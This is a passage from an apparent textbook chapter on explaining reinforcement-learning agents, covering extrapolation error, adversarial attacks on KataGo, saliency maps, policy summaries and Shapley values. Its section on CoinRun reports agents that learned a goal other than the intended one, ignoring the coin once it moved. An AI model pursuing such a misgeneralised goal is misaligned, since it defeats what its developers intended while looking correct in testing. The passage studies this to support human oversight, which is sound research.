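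Sokoban also has no chance events, so plans in it contain no risks. If the delivery robot had a plan of this kind, the plan would show the route through the long corridor, but not the 10% risk of a fall that made the short one worse.

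## States and actions the agent has never tried

Krajna and colleagues found that model-free agents are hard to explain partly because nobody can cover every combination of state and action. This problem would remain even if people could read neural networks, because some of the values a network computes aren't based on any experience.

Suppose the delivery robot moves to a building with a map of 100 cells. Besides its position, it senses 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether a door is open or the floor is wet, and it can move in four directions. Each feature doubles the number of states, so there are 100 × 2²⁰ = 104,857,600 states and about 419 million state-action pairs. A training run of a million steps tries one pair per step, so it covers at most 0.24% of them. A real robot would cover even less because it revisits the same cells.

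Many of these pairs may not matter. If only five of the features affect what happens, there are 100 × 2⁵ × 4 = 12,800 pairs to learn about, and the agent could try each one about 78 times in a million steps. But the network still receives all 20 features, and nobody knows whether some untested combination of the other 15 would change its action.

Missing experience takes several forms, which affect different questions.

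| What is missing | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| States the agent never visited | A closed door blocks the long corridor | What will it do if the door is closed? |
| Actions it never tried in a familiar state | Turning back halfway along the long corridor | Why didn't it turn back? |
| States its own policy avoids | The short corridor, once training is over | Is the short corridor still dangerous? |

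Ordinary use doesn't add data about states and actions that the agent's policy avoids. A year of deliveries would add thousands of records of the long corridor but none of the short one, which the robot's policy avoids. If somebody repaired the short corridor's floor, the new records wouldn't show the repair.

Krajna and colleagues want explanations to reflect the limits of what the decision-maker knows. Here, an explanation would have to include the fact that the robot has no evidence, or no recent evidence. But a trained network doesn't show when evidence is missing or old.

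### Why a network has a value for everything

In a table, an untried action keeps its initial value, and a count of visits would show that the value was never updated. A network, however, computes a number for any input, including states and actions the agent has never tried. *For SALE* (2023) describes the value of an action missing from the data as "effectively a guess", but that guess looks just like a value learned from thousands of trips.

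Most research on these guesses comes from *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. Researchers call the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*, which *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) defines as the gap between an action's true value and its value in a world that contains only the recorded transitions. If the records show one fall in 20 trips through the short corridor, the corridor is worth 10 − 30 × 0.05 = 8.5 in that world, but its true value is 7. With no records near a state and action, the estimate can be "arbitrarily bad", according to *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018).

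Suppose the robot can choose its speed, and its records cover speeds from 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second, with the values rising steadily from 4 to 8. A network that continued this line would give a value of 12 at 1 metre per second, although no delivery is worth more than 10. Experiments in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) show a similar pattern. The recorded actions averaged about 60% to 80% of the maximum size, but the actions with the highest learned values were almost always at the limit of what the agent could do.

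Q-learning makes the problem worse because its update uses the largest estimated value in the next state. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, taking the maximum selects the most optimistic error, and later updates spread it to earlier states. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 5, and the network's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest estimate will average about 6.5. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for the previous step will be about 1.4 too high.

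An agent that keeps acting can correct these errors. It tries the overrated action, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate, as *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out, so researchers usually treat extrapolation error as a problem for offline learning only.

Wrong estimates also matter for explanations in ordinary training, because the agent mainly corrects its overestimates. It soon tries an action that it overrates, but it avoids one that it underrates, as the half-trained robot avoided the short corridor after its single fall. Random exploration helps during training and then stops. Answers to "Why not?" questions about rejected actions therefore often depend on estimates that the agent had little chance to correct.

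Unfamiliar states also cause errors. According to *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), earlier methods for avoiding extrapolation error dealt with untried actions but ignored these states.

### An agent that ignored the coin

An explanation can fit everything an agent did in training and still be wrong. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right end, next to a wall. The explanation "It is trying to reach the coin" would have fit everything the agent did on those levels.

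Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified. The reward was correct, but in the training levels, going right earned as much as going for the coin.

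Looking at the agent's values would not have given the right explanation either. The researchers compared the output of the actor-critic agent's critic on 950 images. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. A developer might conclude from this that the agent was heading for the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent kept going right through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's value was highest just before the wall.

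Varying the coin's position during training made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, even when only 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to reach coins anywhere.

A small share of varied levels may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy with the wrong goal can be almost optimal in training if the situations that would expose it are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended and wrong goals call for different behaviour in 1% of training levels. Failing completely in those levels lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce a policy with the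 wrong goal. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

One remedy is to keep training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible return. An ideal version of this method provably prevents the failure on all the levels available for training. Existing versions made the failure less common in grid worlds but did not eliminate it.

Agents can behave predictably in unfamiliar conditions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one object and then a second. The researchers tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and fitted a score for every object for each agent. In 89.73% of the pairs held out from fitting, the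 scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, but these depended on their training history. They still valued what they had learned to value in the first stage after training on a different object. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Colour mattered more in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. So an explanation in terms of goals can hold in new conditions, but watching the agent in training is not enough to identify the goal.

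### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, and far better than any human. It uses the rules of Go to search through possible moves, so it is not purely model-free. But it evaluates the resulting positions with a neural network trained on games KataGo played against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 search steps per move, which is enough for superhuman play. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured.

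For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. Anyone who used that estimate to explain the position would have thought KataGo was almost certain to win. More search reduced the problem, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. KataGo's evaluations of these positions were wrong even though it had a perfect model of the rules.

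In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings as starting points for 0.08% of its training games. An updated KataGo won all 50 games in one test against the original adversary, but lost 47% of its games after the adversary had trained further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They also tried their own defence, nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist.

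| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Ring attack after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | A different trick, using a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| With further positions added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
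| After nine rounds of defence | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The rows use different amounts of search, so the percentages don't form a single trend. Still, each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on and poorly against new ones. Tseng and colleagues also built a program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that plays only itself may explore too little.

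*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success from combining transformer and conventional layers. Over 720 games from openings that already contained a ring, the adversary's success rate was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% against a conventional network. But the test used the existing adversary, and the other defences had failed only against newly trained ones.

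### Easier games, worse scores

Agents can also fail when nobody is looking for their weaknesses. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games by changing values in the console's memory. Most of the changes made a game easier or only changed its appearance. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one altered version stops all the cars.

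About 130 people each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. On average, people did better on the altered version than on the original in 13 of the games. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the originals, and most did much worse on the altered versions. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 games.

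Maps that highlight the important parts of an image can mislead people about how an agent uses those parts. A trained Pong agent estimates the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally moves up and down with the ball. Maps for this agent mark the ball and both paddles, so it seems to be following everything that matters, but they don't show how it uses each one. Its reliance on the opponent's paddle became clear only when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, and the agent's performance fell.

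Readable policies were more robust, but they also lost performance. Agents that used decision trees to choose actions from a list of objects lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote Atari games so that researchers can change the rules directly. They trained a common type of model-free agent on 15 unmodified games, and most modifications lowered its scores, including some that simplified the games. They caution that some changes alter a game's objective or difficulty, so a lower score does not always mean the agent relied on a shortcut. Their software can run 100 million steps of training from screen images in under an hour on one graphics processor, which makes it practical to check an explanation under many more conditions.

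### What a clean test record guarantees

Testing can support a guarantee if conditions stay the same. Suppose a policy fails on a fraction p of its runs. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is three failures a day for a fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

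The same formula applies to explanations. If an explanation predicts the robot's action correctly in 1,000 states picked at random from its trips, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 0.3% for states from similar trips. The explanation may be much less accurate in other states, as may any surrogate compared with the policy only on states the policy visits.

The bound on the robot's failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3% if some kinds of trip become up to ten times as common as they were in the tests. The tests put no limit on how often the robot will fail when a closed door blocks the long corridor, because that never happened in them. An opponent like KataGo's is worse, because it deliberately creates the conditions in which the policy fails.

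### Checking a policy against a model

Formal verification replaces a sample of runs with a calculation that covers every state the policy can reach. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use a method for policies that always choose the same action in the same state:

1. Begin with the starting state, ask the policy for its action, and use a model of the environment to list every state that could follow.
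2. Do the same for each new state until no more appear.
3. Give the resulting network of states and probabilities to a program called a model checker, which calculates whether a property holds, such as "the probability of a fall is below 0.1".

For the original delivery robot, the calculation covers the junction, the two stretches of the long corridor and the delivery, and the probability of a fall is 0. For the robot with γ = 0.8, which takes the short corridor, the probability is exactly 0.1, so the property does not hold. Running the calculation again with a different action at the junction gives the comparison needed to answer a "why not?" question.

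The time needed to compute the network's action in every reachable state depends on how many there are. The map with 100 cells and 20 features has at most about 105 million. At 10,000 states per second, the network would process them all in just under three hours. With 40 features, it could take about 350 years. A policy may reach only a small fraction of the possible states, which makes the task easier. For a robot that steers by camera, someone would also have to work out what the camera would show in every state.

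The result is exact only for the model, which somebody has to write or estimate from data. Suppose the only data on the short corridor are the 20 trips with one fall. The model checker would then calculate a risk of 0.05 and confirm that it is below 0.1, although the real risk is 0.1.

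## Describing a whole policy from selected behaviour

Model checking is used to check one precise property at a time, such as how likely a fall is. People deciding whether to use an agent, or how closely to supervise it, usually want a more general picture of how it behaves. They could get one by watching the agent, but most of what it does is routine and nobody can watch every run. Researchers have therefore built programs that pick out a few scenes to show or compress many runs into a graph or short description.

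### Picking the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select scenes in which the agent's choice makes a big difference. They define the importance of a state as its highest Q-value minus its lowest:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The importance of the delivery robot's junction is 8.1 − 7 = 1.1. The robot has only one action in each stretch of the long corridor, so the importance there is 0. A one-scene summary would show the robot turning into the long corridor at the junction.

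The program builds its summary while the agent runs in a simulator:

1. Calculate the importance of the current state.
2. Add the state if the summary has room. If the summary is full, add the state only if it is more important than the least important one there, and drop that one.
3. Save the states and actions just before and after it as a clip, because a single moment means little without context.
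4. Wait a number of steps before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap.

In their experiments, Amir and Amir used 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 steps each.

The five most important states may all be alike. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. A less important state can stay in the summary as long as no similar state is more important.

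A clip of the junction shows what the robot does but not why. The clip and the junction's importance would both be the same in the building with the side door.

### Choosing a Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three agents trained on a Pac-Man game for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants saw summaries of two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose which agent they would want to play for them. They earned a bonus for each correct choice.

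In the first experiment, 40 people compared agents using HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips, and clips from the start of play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early in the game.

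The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. In a second experiment, with 48 people, it was significant for all three, with odds 3.1 times as high for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The diversity rule helped most when people compared the two weaker agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. Several people explained their choice between these two by citing a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent.

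People's confidence often did not match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out. The study tested only whether people could tell a better agent from a worse one, which is easier than predicting what an agent will do.

### Critical states and trust

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) use a similar measure to help people decide whether to deploy a robot and when to take control of it. They call a state *critical* if its best Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a chosen threshold. At the junction, the average is 7.55, and the best Q-value exceeds it by 0.55.

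If an agent has no Q-values, the method can use the randomness (entropy) of its action probabilities. A state counts as critical if entropy is low there, meaning the policy strongly prefers a few actions. But the delivery robot always picks the same action in a given state, so its entropy is 0 everywhere and every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues avoid this by training agents with a bonus for acting randomly, so that they act decisively only where it matters. A bonus with a weight of 1 would make the robot's policy easier to summarise but less effective, because the robot would choose the long corridor only about 75% of the time and risk a fall on the other trips.

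The main study used two policies for steering a car on a simulated highway. The researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each, took the 10% most critical states, sorted them into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each cluster. The two policies crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the second failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle.

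Sixty people saw either critical states, random states or a minute of driving. Those who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups did not distinguish significantly between the two. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

An earlier study of 72 people, using the game Pong, is less encouraging. The researchers put together sets of critical states by hand, with at most one error in each set. People's trust fell sharply when a scene showed the agent taking the wrong action. Leaving out a critical state did not significantly reduce trust, although the omission meant that the agent had failed to recognise a situation in which its choice mattered. A missing scene is harder to notice than a bad one because people have to know what should have been there.

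### Where the policy is heading

A state can matter because a mistake there has serious consequences, or because the agent is trying to reach it. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, look for states of the second kind. They first sort states into *meta-states*, groups within which the policy is likely to move from one state to another. To measure this likelihood, they give each possible move a length of −log p, where p is the probability that the agent makes that move under its policy. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route between two states is the most likely one.

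Within each meta-state, the method then picks a few *strategic states* that are far apart and lie on many of the likely routes out. In a grid of four connected rooms, the meta-states matched the rooms almost exactly and the strategic states were the doorways, although the program was not given a floor plan.

In a small version of Pac-Man, Luss and colleagues found that the best-minus-worst measure picked out different states. For an agent that lost points for eating a pill, the measure selected states where Pac-Man was next to the pill. The agent's choice of action mattered there, but it wasn't trying to reach that position.

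Participants also guessed whether an agent had learned to eat food or to hunt the ghost. In 32 valid responses, people guessed more accurately from strategic states than from a visual version of a decision tree (p = 0.01). They marked fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations as unclear, against more than 25% for the tree. The study did not include HIGHLIGHTS clips, so the results don't show whether those clips or strategic states are more useful. In large games, the method considers only states within a few moves of a starting point, so each explanation covers only the policy's behaviour near that point.

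### A policy drawn as a graph

Viewers who see only selected scenes of an agent's behaviour have to work out the general pattern themselves. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) presents the pattern directly, as an *Abstracted Policy Graph*. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. The method needs a policy without random choices, the learned state values, a set of recorded transitions, and states described by yes-or-no features.

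1. Discard transitions in which the agent did something its current policy wouldn't do, and group the rest by action.
2. In each group, calculate how strongly each feature affects the value of the state.
3. Find the strongest effect in any group and split that group in two, according to whether the feature is present. Repeat until no effect is larger than a threshold ε.
4. For each group, count what share of its transitions leads to each other group.

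The effect of a feature f is

I_f = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁)

Here q₀ is the average value of the states without the feature, and p₀ is their share of the group. The states with the feature have average value q₁ and share p₁.

The robot takes the same action, "go on", in both stretches of the long corridor, where the values are 9 and 10. Suppose half the records come from each stretch, and the robot senses whether it is past halfway and whether the lights are on. The halfway feature has an effect of (9 − 10) × √(0.5 × 0.5) = −0.5. The lights don't change the value, so their effect is 0. With ε = 0.3, the method splits the group at the halfway point and ignores the lights.

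The finished graph runs from the junction through the two stretches to the end, with probability 1 on every arrow. A reader can see what the robot will do at each step and which features matter there. In one of Topin and Veloso's own examples, an agent in a simulated factory makes item 1 whenever it has items 2 and 3. A supervisor can check this against the factory's requirements.

In the worst case, the running time is proportional to |F|²n, for |F| features and n transitions. Each split fixes the value of one feature for the states in that group, so the method processes each transition at most |F| times, checking up to |F| features each time. Doubling the number of features can therefore make the method take up to four times as long.

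Topin and Veloso tested the method on randomly generated factories with between 32 and 1,073,741,824 states. Each added feature doubled the number of states, but the number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than the number of features. In factories with 15 features, judgements of whether a feature mattered were correct more than 93% of the time when the graph was based on 10% of the states, and 98.7% of the time when it was based on 80%. Forecasts of later actions were consistently correct in deterministic factories. In the other factories, forecasts were less accurate for actions further in the future.

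These results come from favourable conditions, because Topin and Veloso calculated the policies and values exactly instead of training a network. Three features of the method could also hide things from a reader:

- **Equal values.** The method uses similar values as a sign that the agent treats states alike. As the robot's two buildings showed, equal values can conceal different futures.
- **Rare conditions.** Suppose a wet floor lowers the value by 5 but occurs in only 1% of the records. Its effect is 5 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.5, the same as that of the halfway point.
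- **Endings.** All final states share a single node. A graph of a robot that takes the short corridor would show it reaching the end with probability 1, without separating deliveries from falls.

Topin and Veloso had not yet tested their graphs on users. Later work on teams of agents suggests that several graphs side by side can be hard to use. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how agents coordinated. They got 4.25 out of 6 right with a summary designed to show coordination and 3.1 with a baseline in which they had to compare graphs, but they rated the two similarly.

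### "When do you do that?"

Someone with a single question may not need the whole graph. The system in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) lets people ask a robot questions, such as when it takes a certain action. The system finds the recorded states that match the question, looks for a short logical description that fits those states and excludes the others, and puts that description into words.

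Suppose the delivery robot's records contain four kinds of situation.

| At the junction | Carrying a parcel | Floor wet | Takes the long corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |

A literal answer to "When do you take the long corridor?" would list the first two rows. They differ only in whether the floor is wet, so the system can drop that condition and answer, "When I am at the junction and carrying a parcel." The answer needs both conditions, because each one alone also fits a row in which the robot does something else.

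Hayes and Shah applied their approach to hand-written controllers, tabular reinforcement learning and deep reinforcement learning, and they present it as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults. It depends on a vocabulary that people supply, so no answer could mention "floor wet" unless someone had defined it. Topin and Veloso point out that an operator has to specify the important variables and functions.

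Short descriptions can also imply more than the evidence supports. If the robot had never worked on a wet floor, the first row of the table would be missing, but the shortest answer would be the same. The robot's owner would reasonably assume that the answer covered wet floors too. Adding "and the floor is dry" would limit the answer to what was observed, but answers that included every such condition would no longer be short.

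### What the selection misses

HIGHLIGHTS and the value-based version of critical states rely on the agent's own Q-values, so errors in those values affect which states they select. Suppose the robot stops at the top of a staircase, and its network gives a value of 8 both to turning back and to driving on. The importance is 0, so the summary leaves the scene out. If driving on really means a fall worth −20, the true importance is 28, and the robot's error has kept out the scene its owner most needs to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to recognise states that people would consider important.

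They also warn that their measure may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions, because the measure depends on a worst action that the agent would never consider. Suppose the robot could also drive into a wall at any point, ending the trip with a reward of −20.

| State | Values of the actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 8.1, 7, −20 | 28.1 | 9.7 |
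| First stretch | 9, −20 | 29 | 14.5 |
| Second stretch | 10, −20 | 30 | 15 |

The junction now comes last by both measures, although it is the only place where the robot has a real decision to make.

Changing the score can help with one problem and cause another. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) rank whole runs instead of single states. They multiply each state's best-minus-worst gap by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, then average the result over the run. Among Lunar Lander runs recorded throughout training, the five ranked highest by the gap alone had an average reward of 117 and lasted until time ran out, while the top five by the new score averaged 207. To explain a top run, they force the agent to take a different action at each step and show that it then does worse.

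This is useful for showing what an agent does when things go well, but a developer looking for faults would learn little from a score that favours successful runs. Clifford F and colleagues also found less benefit when all the runs came from a fully trained agent, because those runs were nearly identical.

Whatever score it uses, a program can select only scenes that the agent encountered. Five clips of 40 steps show at most 200 of the roughly 105 million states for the robot with 20 extra sensors. The runs the program selects from may also be too few to include rare situations. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 1,000 runs, there is a 95% chance that it won't appear in any of 50.

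### Better ways to choose scenes

The diversity rule and Huang and colleagues' clusters stop one kind of scene from filling the summary by spreading the selection over more of what the agent has done. The selection is still limited to behaviour the agent has already shown.

Comparing an agent with a second one can reveal scenes that a summary based on the first agent's values would omit. In *I Don't Think So* (2022), Amitai and Amir argue that separate summaries are a poor way to compare two agents, and instead show states in which the agents disagree about what to do. For the robots with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.8, such a summary would show the junction, where they choose different corridors. It would also show the staircase if one robot turned back and the other drove on, but not if both had learned the same mistake. Few researchers have worked on such comparisons. Saulières lists eight works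 that summarise a policy through critical states and only two that compare policies.

Another approach chooses scenes by what they would teach the viewer. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) criticises importance scores for not accounting for what the viewer already believes. An owner who knows about the bad patch of floor learns little from a clip of the junction. The paper's method estimates what the viewer believes about the agent's reward and selects demonstrations accordingly.

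*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) tests summaries for people who may have to take over from an agent. It trains a group of networks on only the runs in a candidate summary, then measures how well they predict the agent's behaviour in other runs. This at least checks whether a summary contains information about scenes it leaves out. But people may learn different things than the networks do from the same runs, and the test runs also come from the agent's usual behaviour.

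*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) also lets users request scenes themselves by describing a sequence of events, such as the robot starting at the junction with a parcel and later falling. The tool translates the description into temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, and plays matching video clips. In user studies, people without special training could write these queries, and the tool helped them find faulty behaviour.

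Letting the user decide what is important removes the dependence on the agent's values. It also brings back the weakness of "why not?" questions, since nobody will ask about a danger they haven't thought of. However, a request can reveal a gap in the recorded runs that a fixed summary would not hint at. An inspector who asked for clips of the robot facing a closed door would get none, and would learn that the runs contain no evidence about that case.

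## Explaining the neural network that computes the policy

People can use clips, graphs and queries to describe what an agent does without examining the network that picks its actions. That network fully determines the actions, and a developer can read every number in it, but the numbers mean nothing to a reader. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing agents with networks that are small by current standards but still have about 1.1 million weights each.

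A weight sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another, but its influence on the action depends on all the weights before and after it. Even the size of a weight is little help in understanding the policy. In a common type of network, each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. A developer could double the weights and bias leading into a unit and halve the weights leading out, and the network would still compute the same output for every image. Two very different lists of weights can therefore produce the same policy.

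Besides searching a network's activity for concepts and plans, as researchers did with the Sokoban players, there are two main ways to make a policy understandable. Researchers can trace a decision back to the inputs that affected it, or replace the network with something people can read.

### Blurring parts of the picture

A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over the agent's input image, with the brightest colours on the parts that most affect the output. Greydanus and colleagues make one by hiding small parts of the image:

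1. Blur one patch of the image.
2. Feed the altered image to the network and measure how much the output changes.
3. Do the same for patches all over the image.
4. Colour each patch by the size of the change it caused.

If I is the image and A is a blurred copy of it, the altered image is

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

Here M is a mask, with a value for each pixel that is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it. The researchers blur the patch because the simpler method of covering it with a grey square would add edges that weren't in the original, and the network might react to those. The score for the patch is

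S = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

where uₐ is the network's raw score for action a on the original image, before it converts the scores into probabilities, and u′ₐ is the score on the altered one. A second map uses the change in the critic's value instead. The images are 80 pixels square and the patches are five pixels apart, so each map takes 256 blurs.

Suppose the delivery robot steers by camera, and its network gives raw scores of 2.0 to the long corridor and 0.5 to the short one. Blurring the warning sign changes the scores to 1.0 and 1.1, so S = ½ (1.0² + 0.6²) = 0.68. Blurring a picture on the wall changes only the short corridor's score, from 0.5 to 0.4, so S = 0.005. The map would be bright over the sign and dark over the picture.

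S uses raw scores, so it can be large even when the robot's behaviour doesn't change. If a blur raised both scores by 1, S would be 1, more than for the sign, but the probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the scores. Greydanus and colleagues chose raw scores because they gave sharper maps.

Their maps changed how they understood an agent that played Pong. The agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached the agent's paddle, the map marked little except that paddle, and didn't mark the ball at all. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and the opponent behaved predictably.

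They also tested the maps in a case where they knew the right answer. They trained networks to imitate a strong player and added a row of "hint" pixels to each frame. For some networks, the hints encoded the strong player's most likely action, and for others they were random. They couldn't tell the two kinds of network apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. This is good evidence that a map can reveal an input the network relies on. It doesn't confirm the account of the Pong agent, because that account also explains why the map looked as it did.

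### Testing claims drawn from the maps

Researchers have rarely checked such accounts. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues therefore tested three claims of their own, using versions of Atari games that let them change the game's state, such as the position of an object. Blurring an image, by contrast, can produce one that the game would never show, so the network's response to it may mean little.

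The first claim was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and saliency maps are bright around it, which suggests that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the whole scene, the bright area did not reliably follow, and its brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was. The map is therefore not good evidence that the agents aim at tunnels. The test doesn't rule out aiming, though, because it didn't measure where the agents sent the ball.

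The second claim came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it occasionally, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's brightness on the map barely changed. The agent somehow depended on the displayed score, but the map was almost no help in predicting which changes would lower its reward.

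Enemies in Amidar also seemed to light up as they came near, as if the agent had learned to watch for close ones. But when the researchers moved enemies nearer or further away, it had no significant effect on the brightness of any of the five enemies.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Their tests covered only two games and one training algorithm, so they can't show how often explanations based on these maps are wrong, but they do show that a convincing map can accompany a false explanation. Greydanus and colleagues used maps to explore the behavior of a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent. The map showed that the agent wasn't tracking the ghosts, so they checked the reward and found that it included no penalty for being caught by one.

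### Dividing the credit between inputs

Hiding one input at a time fails when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose the robot has a sensor that detects a wet floor, and the caretaker always switches on a warning lamp when the floor is wet. A robot that can use either signal will make the same choice if it loses one, so a map made this way would mark neither.

*Shapley values* avoid this by considering every combination of inputs. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way of dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the features of the state. Let v(C) be the result when only the features in the set C are known. With n features, the share of feature i is

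φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. This is easier to picture as an average. Reveal the features one by one in a random order, note how much the result changes when feature i appears, and average that change over all possible orders. Shapley proved that no other rule meets a short list of fairness conditions, among them that the shares add up to the total and that a feature which never makes a difference gets nothing.

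For an agent, someone first has to decide which result to divide. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed that earlier applications had confused different quantities. The same researchers set out the full theory in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which separates three:

- **Action:** the probability that the agent chooses a particular action.
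- **Predicted value:** the return that an observer would forecast from the known features, while the agent itself still sees everything.
- **Performance:** the return the agent would really get if it had to act on the known features alone in this state, and saw everything in all others.

They fill in unknown features by averaging over the states that the policy visits and that match what is known.

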